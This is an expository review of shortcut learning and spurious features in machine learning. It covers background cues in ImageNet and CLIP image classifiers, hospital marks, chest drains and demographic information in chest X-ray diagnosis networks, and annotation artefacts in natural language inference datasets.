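Strong spurious cues usually raise a model's accuracy, but they can also lower it, as they did in 15.7% of the classes studied. For example, the body of a car is a spurious cue for the class "car wheel", because wheels usually come with cars. Average accuracy on car wheels was 54.2 percentage points lower on the images with the strongest cues than on those with the weakest. A visible car body is even better evidence for one of ImageNet's several classes of car, so the models often chose one of those instead.

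Many of these errors are debatable. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the images with the strongest cues contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of those with the weakest cues. A model that answers "sports car" for a photograph of a whole sports car labeled "car wheel" has hardly made a mistake. The low accuracy on images with strong cues may therefore reflect poor labels as much as misleading cues.

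Two classes can also share a cue. Jets of water appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but Neuhaus and colleagues found that they were more common in the fireboat images, so models mistook many fountains for fireboats. These errors lower accuracy on the ordinary test set, where a developer may notice them. Ordinary test accuracy does not measure errors on images of feeders without hummingbirds, because every test image contains an object from one of the classes.

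### How CLIP classifies a photograph

CLIP models learn from captions with the help of two encoders. One turns a picture into a list of numbers $x$, and the other turns a text into a list $t$ of the same length. Training increases the similarity

$$\cos(x,t) = \frac{x \cdot t}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert t \rVert}$$

between each picture and its own caption, and reduces it between mismatched pairs. To classify a new picture, a user writes a sentence such as "A photo of a flamingo" for every possible class and picks the one most similar to the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes.

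CLIP models had done well on robustness tests designed around the failures of ImageNet models. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, suspected that these tests overstated CLIP's robustness, because collections of web captions could contain different spurious correlations from those in ImageNet. They built CounterAnimal to look for those correlations.

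They collected recent photographs of ImageNet animals from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They removed unclear pictures and any in which the animal did not fill most of the frame, and labelled the backgrounds by hand with categories such as water, grass, snow and sky. They then classified the photographs with one CLIP model, using all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible labels, and kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate became the "easy" group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate became the "hard" group. The set has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The CLIP model used for selection recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow and 70.91% of those on grass.

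Wang, Lin and colleagues then tested many other models. In the table, ViT-B/32 is a ViT-B that divides the image into patches 32 pixels wide. ViT-H/14 is a much larger model that uses smaller patches. LAION-400M, LAION-2B and DFN-5B are collections of captioned web images, of which DFN-5B is the most strictly filtered.

| Network | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
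| ViT-B/32 (selecting model) | LAION-400M captions | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.18 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B captions | 72.94% | 48.74% | 24.20 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's captions | 69.13% | 45.62% | 23.51 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet labels | 79.84% | 64.36% | 15.48 |
| ViT-H/14 | DFN-5B captions | 88.55% | 79.13% | 9.42 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet labels | 89.12% | 81.47% | 7.65 |

The drop was about eight points larger for OpenAI's CLIP model than for the ImageNet model with the same type of network. Wang, Lin and colleagues concluded that CounterAnimal captures spurious features specific to CLIP and that ImageNet models are more robust to them.

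The two kinds of model overlap a good deal, however. A higher-resolution version of the ViT-H/14 dropped by only 6.56 points, less than any ImageNet model in the study, while the ImageNet-trained AlexNet dropped by 20.31. Drops also tend to shrink as models become more accurate, and the ImageNet ViT-B/32 was more accurate than its CLIP counterparts even on the easy photographs. Comparing models with similar accuracy on the easy group removes much of the difference:

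| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.11% | 52.17% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's captions | 73.08% | 56.56% |
| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.37% | 56.12% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B (filtered) | 80.36% | 64.24% |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.84% | 64.36% |

Only the LAION model does clearly worse than its ImageNet match. The trend lines that Wang, Lin and colleagues fitted to all their models still show an advantage for ImageNet training, but these pairs suggest that the choice of captions matters too. More data alone made little difference for the CLIP ViT-B/16, where moving from LAION-400M to the larger LAION-2B reduced the drop only from 20.94 to 20.00 points. Training on filtered captions reduced it more, to 16.12 points with DataComp-1B and 14.42 with DFN-2B.

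The researchers also checked whether the easy backgrounds were more common in web data. They searched LAION-5B, a larger dataset related to the LAION collections in the table, for each animal's name and counted backgrounds among the 100 closest matches. The easy background was more common for about four fifths of the animals, though many of the counts were tiny. Polar bears, for example, appeared on snow 17 times and on grass once. Arctic foxes were an exception, with 23 pictures on snow and 26 on grass.

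### Choosing photographs by one model's errors

The selecting model's drop of 30.18 points is partly a product of the selection. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on each of two backgrounds, and each background has 100 photographs. The two measured accuracies would differ by about 5.5 points on average by chance alone, and the difference would pass the five-point threshold almost half the time. Labeling the background with the higher accuracy "easy" makes this noise look like an effect of the background. A model whose errors were unrelated to the selecting model's would show no such difference on average.

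Noise of this kind cannot explain most of the drop on CounterAnimal, because CLIP models that were not used in the selection also have large drops. But the selection also favours any systematic weakness that other CLIP models share with the selecting model, including sensitivity to the wording of the prompt. Wang, Lin and colleagues had used a single prompt, "A photo of" followed by the animal's name. When they averaged over 80 prompts, the selecting model's drop fell from 30.18 to 23.46 points, and that of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 fell from 23.51 to 20.12. They concluded that their selection had overfitted mainly to the wording and less to the model. ImageNet classifiers don't use prompts, so this problem cannot affect them.

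Wang, Lin and colleagues also rebuilt the benchmark with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 as the selecting model, which reversed the ranking. The table gives the drops for three ViT-B/32 networks.

| Training data | Groups chosen with CLIP | Groups chosen with an ImageNet model |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M captions | 30.18 (selecting model) | 19.71 |
| OpenAI's captions | 23.51 | 19.84 |
| ImageNet labels | 15.48 | 22.85 |

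The ranking of the two kinds of model therefore depends on which kind was used to choose the photographs. Wang, Lin and colleagues interpret the reversal as evidence that CLIP and ImageNet models learn different spurious features. The reversal would also occur if the two kinds of model made errors on different photographs for other reasons, such as pose or the way they separate similar species.

The rebuilt benchmark also provides evidence that CLIP and ImageNet models share some of these features. Every model in the table drops by at least 15 points on both versions. Wang, Lin and colleagues list the backgrounds chosen for nine animals, and eight of the animals have the same easy background in both versions. The hard backgrounds seem to differ more. Ostriches, for example, were easiest on bare ground for both of the models used to choose backgrounds, but hardest in water for the CLIP model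 and among rocks for the ImageNet model.

### Differences other than training data

Even results on an unbiased set of photographs could not establish that training data alone caused the difference between the two kinds of model. The ImageNet models had learned from labelled examples to separate exactly the 1,000 classes in the test, while the CLIP models had to rely on their text encoders' representations of class names such as "bulbul" and "water ouzel".

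How a classifier is built can affect its use of spurious features even when the image encoder stays the same. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe et al., 2025) compared zero-shot classification with linear classifiers trained on the output of CLIP's image encoder. The zero-shot method was more robust to a dataset's spurious correlations because it had never trained on that dataset's labels. In a case study of skin lesions, training a linear classifier risked amplifying hidden correlations. These results favour zero-shot models, the opposite of the ranking on CounterAnimal.

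Wang, Lin and colleagues made a dataset, ColoredCOCO, to separate the effect of the training objective from that of the data. It has nine object classes, and each class has its own background colour in 80% of its training images. They fine-tuned CLIP models on these images, either with captions or with an added classifier and ordinary labels. On test images with other background colours, training with captions gave no notable advantage, even when the captions named the background colour. This supports the view that the data matter more than the objective, although both versions started from the same pretrained models.

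They also prove a result about a simplified CLIP model with linear encoders, one core feature and one spurious feature. The core feature has mean 1 and variance $\sigma_c^2$, the spurious feature has mean $\mu_s$ and variance $\sigma_s^2$, and the two agree with probability $p$ in training. If $p$ is close to 1 and the spurious feature is strong enough, the error on test examples where they disagree is at least about $1 - \Phi(\kappa)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and

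$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_c^2 + 2 - 2\mu_s p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_c^2)^2\sigma_c^2 + (2\mu_s p - 1)^2\sigma_s^2}}.$$

If $\sigma_c = 1$, $\sigma_s = 0.5$ and $\mu_s = 2$, then $\kappa$ approaches −0.4 as $p$ approaches 1, so the model gets at least about 66% of these examples wrong. "Strong enough" means that $\mu_s$ is at least $(\sigma_c^2+2)/2$, which is 1.5 here. As in the experiments of Hermann and colleagues, a feature with large values can dominate a core feature. The theorem shows that training on captions does not prevent this, but not that CLIP is worse than a supervised network.

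### Similar species or misleading backgrounds?

A drop in accuracy between two groups of photographs does not show what caused the errors. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, argue that most of the errors on CounterAnimal have little to do with backgrounds. They divided each image into clusters of similar patches, hid one cluster at a time from a CLIP ViT-B/16 and measured how much the image's similarity to the predicted label fell, which gave them a heatmap of the regions that supported the prediction. If the heatmap for a wrong answer mainly overlapped the background, they counted the error as background-driven.

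The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Of these errors, 6.23% on easy photographs and 7.26% on hard ones were background-driven. That is about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, so background-driven errors account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. Confusions between similar-looking classes, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, made up 60.4% of the errors. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that the two groups can differ in more than background. For instance, flamingos in the sky have a different pose from flamingos standing in water.

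The heatmaps probably understate the role of the background, because they show only what supported the wrong answer. The right answer can also lose because its usual background is missing. Suppose a label's score is the sum of the evidence for it, as was roughly true in the Waterbirds network. A jaguar's appearance gives "jaguar" 10 points and "cheetah" 11, and water adds 2 points to "jaguar". The model then labels a jaguar in water correctly, by 12 points to 11, but labels the same animal in a tree a cheetah, by 11 to 10. The heatmap for "cheetah" would highlight the cat, and the method would count the error as a confusion between similar species, although only the background had changed.

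### The same animal on a different background

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, removed the backgrounds by using a segmentation model to cut each photograph into objects. They placed each object on plain grey, enlarged it to fill the frame and had CLIP classify the one most likely to be the animal. If backgrounds caused the whole accuracy gap between easy and hard photographs, removing them should have closed it. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. They conclude that much of the remaining gap arises because the hard photographs are harder to classify regardless of background.

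The procedure used the true label to choose the object, which no deployed system could do. This had little effect on the result, since a method that chose the object without the label left a difference of 8.8 points. The enlargement is a more serious complication because it also evens out the size of the animals, so some of the 6.5-point reduction may be unrelated to backgrounds. Segmentation quality also mattered, and a weaker segmentation model left a difference of 12.7 points.

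With AlphaCLIP, a variant that receives the animal's outline as an extra input, the difference fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is a weaker test, because the background remains in the image and can still influence the answer. On Waterbirds, removing backgrounds raised ordinary CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 83.6% to 96.0%, while AlphaCLIP reached only 89.1%.

Backgrounds therefore probably account for somewhat less than half of the difference on CounterAnimal for this model, but far more than the tenth that the heatmaps suggest. This matters when the dataset is used to judge correction methods. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) includes it among its tests of methods that remove a concept from the internal representations of CLIP and two other encoders. A method that perfectly removed the background might still leave a large difference between the easy and hard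 groups.

Agarwal and colleagues built a dataset called COVAR to vary one factor at a time. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. A CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 23.78 percentage points lower on the edited images than on the originals. The drop varied widely by class, from little or none in three classes to more than 50 points in three others.

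This drop is larger than the one for the same type of model on CounterAnimal, so COVAR partly restores the argument that backgrounds affect CLIP's predictions. COVAR is meant to hold the object constant, which CounterAnimal cannot do with natural photographs. But the editing model can alter the object or leave visible flaws, and some of the combinations would be rare in real photographs, so the drop does not measure the effect of backgrounds alone.

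COVAR also provides a check on the heatmap method. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 misclassified 47.8% of the images with new backgrounds, and Agarwal and colleagues classed 15.6% of those errors as background-driven. These errors make up about 7.5% of all the images, which is less than a third of the 23.78-point drop. Since they meant to change only the background, the method must miss many errors caused by changing it, unless flaws in the editing caused most of the drop.

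They then made further versions of the edited images by changing the viewpoint or the object's size, position or orientation. Changing the size had the strongest effect on background-driven errors, whose share rose to 33.9% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 as its accuracy fell to 25.0%. Finer patches seemed to help. Among models trained on DataComp-1B, the share was 30.5% for a ViT-B/16 and 50.7% for a ViT-B/32. The effect of size fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks relied more on the bird when it was larger. This effect could not appear in CounterAnimal because its makers had discarded photographs with small animals.

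### Models that answer in words

Multimodal chatbots that contain a CLIP encoder could inherit its dependence on backgrounds. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested two early ones, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5. To save computing time, they had each model choose from only 20 easily confused labels per animal. The table includes a CLIP model that chose from the same labels.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) | Drop as a share of easy accuracy |
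|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 47.99% | 39.73% | 8.26 | 17% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.06% | 30.09% | 9.97 | 25% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 86.38% | 72.12% | 14.26 | 17% |

The chatbots' accuracy fell by fewer percentage points, but it was lower to begin with. Relative to its accuracy on the easy photographs, MiniGPT-4 lost about as much as CLIP, and LLaVA-1.5 lost more. The chatbots' low scores may also partly reflect the scoring method, since the researchers ranked the labels by the probability the language model assigned to each one as a reply. When the researchers instead asked whether a named animal was in the picture, the chatbots often said yes when it was not.

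These two models are far weaker than those of 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. In the 2026 conflict tests of Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, prompts often failed to control whether a model used the foreground or the background, so a user cannot assume that a chatbot will ignore the background when told to.

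## Hospital marks and chest drains in X-ray diagnosis

Chest X-rays also have a kind of background, which includes traces of the hospital and scanner that produced the image and often tubes or wires from the patient's treatment. A diagnostic network can use any of these. Whether it should depends partly on when in a patient's care doctors use the network and on what else they know about the patient.

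### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and used X-rays from an Indiana hospital network as an external test. The pneumonia label applied to 34.2% of the 42,396 Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the 112,120 NIH images and 1.0% of the 3,807 Indiana images.

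They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random image with the disease scores higher than a random image without it, counting ties as half. The table gives AUCs on new images.

| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

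The networks trained on images from one hospital did worse on images from the other. The network trained on both had a high AUC, 0.931, on the pooled images, but within each hospital it did only about as well as the network trained there alone.

### How a hospital mark produces a high AUC

In a simple case, two hospitals each supply 10,000 X-rays, with pneumonia rates of 34% and 1%. A classifier whose only input is a mark identifying the hospital gives every image from the first hospital the same high score and every image from the second the same low score.

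- There are 3,400 + 100 images with pneumonia, so 97.1% of them come from the first hospital.
- There are 6,600 + 9,900 images without pneumonia, so 60% of them come from the second.
- In a random pair of one image with pneumonia and one without, the classifier ranks them correctly with probability 0.971 × 0.6 = 0.583 and wrongly with probability 0.029 × 0.4 = 0.011. The other 0.406 are ties.

$$\text{AUC} = 0.583 + \tfrac12 \times 0.406 \approx 0.79.$$

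Within either hospital, the classifier gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is 0.5 and doctors cannot use it to identify which patients have pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues did the same calculation for their own test set and got an AUC of 0.861. Their figure is higher mainly because the NIH supplied almost three times as many test images as Mount Sinai, so about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH, where pneumonia was rare. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gave a higher AUC than any of their networks achieved within a single hospital.

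It also explains most of the AUC of 0.931. About three quarters of the pairs in the pooled test set consist of a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia and an NIH image without it. Given the network's AUCs within the two hospitals, it must have ranked at least 97% of these mixed pairs correctly.

A network trained to identify the hospital an X-ray came from was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, but cropping these out would not prevent it from identifying the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Scanner settings and image compression may leave traces throughout the picture, as cameras do in ordinary photographs.

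Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in prevalence caused networks to use the hospital to predict pneumonia. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed. The second column below is the AUC that the hospital's identity alone would give at each set's hospital rates.

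| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Pooled test images | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the networks did on pooled images. They also seemed to do worse in Indiana, but this is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the lowest Indiana figure (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps with the interval for the balanced set. In the natural data, the network trained on both hospitals had a higher AUC in Indiana than either of the other networks. So the evidence that the hospital mark inflated the test results is stronger than the evidence that it made diagnosis worse elsewhere.

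The difference in prevalence had at least two sources. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients who were too unstable to go to the radiology department, so pneumonia was probably more common among them. Mount Sinai cases were also labelled positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. If one service had to decide which patients from both hospitals to examine first, a real difference in prevalence would be useful information, but a difference in labelling habits would not.

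Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency scans with 100% accuracy, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient scans and 32.8% in the emergency scans. The researchers learned only after inspecting the images that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed.

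### COVID-19 images from separate sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams trained networks on positive images from one source and negative images from another. This amounts to prevalences of 100% and 0% in the calculation above, so any mark that identifies the source has an AUC of 1.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built a dataset of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites, and the negative ones came from the NIH. Networks trained on this dataset did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Valencia in Spain. They had expected better results from training on the Valencia images, because the positive and negative cases came from the same region, but the networks trained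 on those images also did well on images from their own sources and poorly on the others.

DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. Both changes were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. In another image, moving the shoulders up to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive collection, raised the odds about 700-fold.

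The researchers also considered whether performance dropped because the Valencia cases were harder to diagnose. Scientific papers probably show clear cases of COVID-19, while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests and could include patients whose lungs looked normal. But performance still dropped when the researchers counted only the Valencia images in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

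Changing the network made little difference, as a simpler convolutional network and a linear classifier on fixed ImageNet features had the same problem. Janizek told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that architecture had a limited impact and better data had a large one. By contrast, the digit patch misled an MLP but could not affect a Deep Sets model. The COVID-19 datasets contained many cues to the source at once, with no exceptions, so a design that missed one cue could still use another. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital supply both positive and negative images.

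A good result at a new hospital does not prove that a network uses signs of disease. In both datasets, patients' positions differed in a similar way between positive and negative images, so a network could still use position at the new hospital. It could also still recognise a patient's sex, which would help wherever infection rates differed between men and women. More recently, *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* tested a classifier for COVID-19 and other viral pneumonia on images from an independent hospital. The researchers acknowledge that they did not mask the markers or everything outside the lungs to check for shortcuts.

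### Drains in collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. A drain in an X-ray therefore suggests that someone has already diagnosed the patient. The drain is also much easier to see than many collapsed lungs.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain. The researchers then labelled the drains in the test set and found that the network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The cases without drains matter more, because an untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening.

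Murali and colleagues found a similar difference in their own network, with AUCs of 0.94 and 0.74. They compared both groups with the same set of patients without a pneumothorax, so differences among those patients cannot explain the result. The network also had a lower mean prediction depth on a dataset where every pneumothorax patient had a drain than on one where none did.

However, patients with drains might have collapses that are easier to see for other reasons. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Slicing Through Bias*. They trained networks on the NIH images and on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford. The networks gave pneumothorax a higher probability when a drain was visible, even among patients without a pneumothorax. This resembles the test in which ImageNet models labelled a feeder without a bird as "hummingbird". A better test would compare two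 versions of the same X-ray that differ in only one respect. *RoentMod* describes a model that makes synthetic changes to chest X-rays to find and correct shortcuts.

It is uncertain how common drains are in the NIH data. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found them in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in their test set. Olesen and colleagues used a different sample, labelled by a mixture of radiologists and non-experts, and found drains in 49.5% of men and 42.8% of women with a pneumothorax.

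### Diagnosis, monitoring and finding the drain

Hospitals everywhere use drains to treat collapsed lungs, so the correlation between the two may hold at every hospital where researchers test a network. Zech and colleagues warn that models exploiting common medical practice may generalise well but still have little clinical use. The correlation no longer holds when doctors use the model at a different stage of care.

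In an emergency department, the task is to find untreated collapsed lungs. Few of these patients have a drain, so a network that depends on drains will miss many of them. The drain is therefore a harmful spurious feature here, and the relevant figure from Murali and colleagues is 0.74.

On a ward where every patient already has a drain, doctors want to know whether the lung has expanded again. The drain cannot help answer this, because it is in every image. If the network adds the same amount to each patient's score for the drain, the ranking and AUC among these patients do not change. But the higher scores can cause false alarms if the hospital keeps the old alarm threshold. The AUC of 0.94 does not measure performance on this task, because it compares treated patients who have a pneumothorax with a general set of patients who do not.

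A third kind of system detects the drain and checks its position. *Review of Artificial Intelligence for Automated Assessment of Lines, Drains, and Airways* reports an AUC of 0.99 for detecting drains. Another model recognised 86% of badly placed drains and 92% of well-placed ones. For these systems the drain is the core feature, and a collapsed lung could become a spurious one if a network learned to use it to predict a drain.

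Commercial systems now do well on pneumothorax overall. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* used CT scans to confirm findings at hospitals in two countries and reports that the system performed best on conspicuous findings, particularly pneumothorax and fractures. Results varied between centres, and the researchers recommend local validation. For an emergency department, that validation would have to include enough patients without drains.

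### A sex difference that may come from drains

Networks also detect pneumothorax with different accuracy in men and women, even when the training set contains equal numbers of each. Olesen and colleagues argue that chest drains explain much of this difference. In CheXpert, about half of both the men and the women with a pneumothorax had a drain. Among patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of the men had a drain but only 14.7% of the women. A classifier that used only the drain would therefore have an AUC of about 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women.

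When the researchers balanced the test set so that drains were equally common in men and women, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant. This does not prove the difference was gone, and they note that differences in patients' other illnesses could also contribute. They found a possible second case in atelectasis, where part of the lung fails to inflate. They checked images without the condition and found heart-monitor cables in 95% of those from the cluster where the network did worst and 10% of those from the cluster where it did best.

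A gap between demographic groups can also arise because the groups have different diseases. To avoid this, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives every group the same mix of findings and labels before comparing them.

### Race in medical images

Networks can also predict demographic information from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, a task that radiologists generally considered impossible. On chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99.

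The researchers could not find a simple explanation. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, disease labels gave at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. The networks still worked without the brightest pixels, which contain information about bone density, and usually with only one ninth of the image. Some worked on images filtered so heavily that no anatomy was recognisable. Information this widespread would be hard to remove by editing the images.

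The result may not apply to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* studied ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex well, including at another institution, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalise well. The researchers conclude that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differed between groups.

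Although a network can learn to predict race, a diagnostic network does not necessarily use race to make its diagnoses. As with the Waterbirds networks, its features may contain information that the output layer does not use.

### Removing demographic information at one hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) investigated both questions in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC, a collection of X-rays from Boston, to detect four conditions, one of which was the absence of any abnormality. For each model, they measured how well a new classifier could predict age, race or sex from the model's features, and the fairness gap, which is the difference between two groups in how often the model misses disease.

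Models whose features contained more demographic information tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to recognise images without abnormalities, and 0.59 for sex when it was to detect pneumothorax. These correlations suggest but don't prove that the models use the information. Some of the gap could arise even in a model that uses age correctly. If a disease is more common in older people, such a model will give them higher scores, so it will miss fewer of their cases at a fixed threshold.

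Several training methods reduced the gaps within the Boston data. Models trained the standard way missed enlarged hearts about 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in another. Group DRO and adversarial training could both close this gap with little change in AUC. Group DRO minimises the error on the worst group, while adversarial training penalises a network if another network can predict the patient's group from its features. But fairer models did worse on some other measures. When the task was to recognise images without abnormalities, models with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences between groups in how well the predicted probabilities matched the actual rates.

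The improvement did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. The researchers compared fairness in Boston with fairness on outside data for 16 combinations of condition and demographic attribute. In five of them, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relation was positive but weak. For age and fluid around the lungs, the correlation was 0.98, so choosing a fair model in Boston worked very well. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50. The evidence is narrower for race than for age and sex because only one of the outside X-ray collections recorded race.

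A model's fairness can disappear when it is used at another hospital. One model, trained at Stanford to recognise images without abnormalities, wrongly declared ill patients healthy at almost the same rate for women and men there. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

Still, removing demographic information helped on average. Across 42 tests on outside data, choosing the model whose features contained the least information about a patient's group led to smaller gaps between groups than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original data. Adversarial training had the best average result of the methods tested. But a hospital that adopts such a model would have to check the model's error rates on its own patients.

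Training on radiologists' reports instead of disease labels does not seem to avoid the problem. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, which learned from X-rays and text. On 666 Stanford images, it was about as accurate as three radiologists, but the rate at which it missed disease differed more between demographic groups than theirs did.

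### When age or sex is a legitimate predictor

Demographic information can help a model diagnose disease because some diseases are more common in some groups. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, give the examples of breast cancer in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin. Ignoring these differences could make a model less accurate, but relying on them too heavily could cause it to miss breast cancer in a man or melanoma on dark skin.

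Yang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model's reliance on an attribute should match the attribute's true causal effect on the disease. This standard is easier to apply to sex and breast cancer than to race, which may affect health through social conditions that vary between places and over time. They leave the decision about such indirect effects to the people who deploy the model.

Brown and colleagues call a model's use of an attribute a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without making it considerably more accurate. To test for shortcuts, they train many versions of a diagnostic network with an extra output that predicts age, rewarding some versions for encoding age and penalizing others. If the versions that encode more age information are also less fair, the network uses age as a shortcut.

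They tried this on NIH images of fluid around the lungs. Fairness depended strongly on age encoding when they removed cases to make the patients with fluid about 11 years older on average than the others, but not when they balanced the ages. Networks from the two datasets that could predict age equally well, to within about nine years, differed greatly in fairness. Their performance changed by an average of 47% per decade of age if they were trained on the biased data and by 1.6% if they were trained on the balanced data. So the amount of age information in a network was a poor guide to whether that information did harm.

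In a separate skin-disease model, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The model encoded age strongly and missed more acne in older patients, but changing the amount of age information had no statistically significant effect on fairness. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut did not cause the difference. The evidence is less clear than their conclusion suggests, because the correlation of −0.18 was close to the −0.22 in the original NIH data, where they did report a shortcut. Their definition also leaves the user to decide what counts as a considerable gain in accuracy.

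Even when age is a cause of a disease and a network uses it accurately, using it can be a mistake if the doctor accounts for age separately. Suppose a patient's age multiplies the odds of a disease by four, and a network has already included this in its estimate of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A doctor who thinks the estimate is based on the lungs alone will adjust it for age again and arrive at even odds, or 50%. Age is therefore a spurious feature for a network meant to report only what the lungs look like, though a network that works without a doctor may need to use it.

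## Single words in language tasks

Deleting a word from a sentence can change its meaning, and with it the correct label, whereas erasing a chest drain from an X-ray doesn't change the patient's diagnosis. This makes it harder to say which words are spurious features. Much of the argument about them concerns natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the label "neutral").

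### Labels that show in one sentence

For SNLI, a standard NLI dataset, crowd workers read a premise, such as a photo caption, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. MultiNLI, made later in the same way, covers more kinds of text. The label describes how the premise and hypothesis relate, so neither alone should reveal it.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right for 67.0% of SNLI's test examples, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

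They traced these cues, which they call annotation artefacts, to the workers' habits. A quick way to contradict a premise is to negate it, so "nobody" and "no" became signs of contradiction. "Sleeping" also became one because it contradicts almost any activity, as did "cat", probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. Workers often made neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose or a cause, which made those hypotheses longer. The instructions may also have contributed, since their sample entailment included "animals outdoors" and both words became signs of entailment. However, no single word predicts many labels, and the five words most typical of contradiction in SNLI each appear in at most 3.2% of its contradictions.

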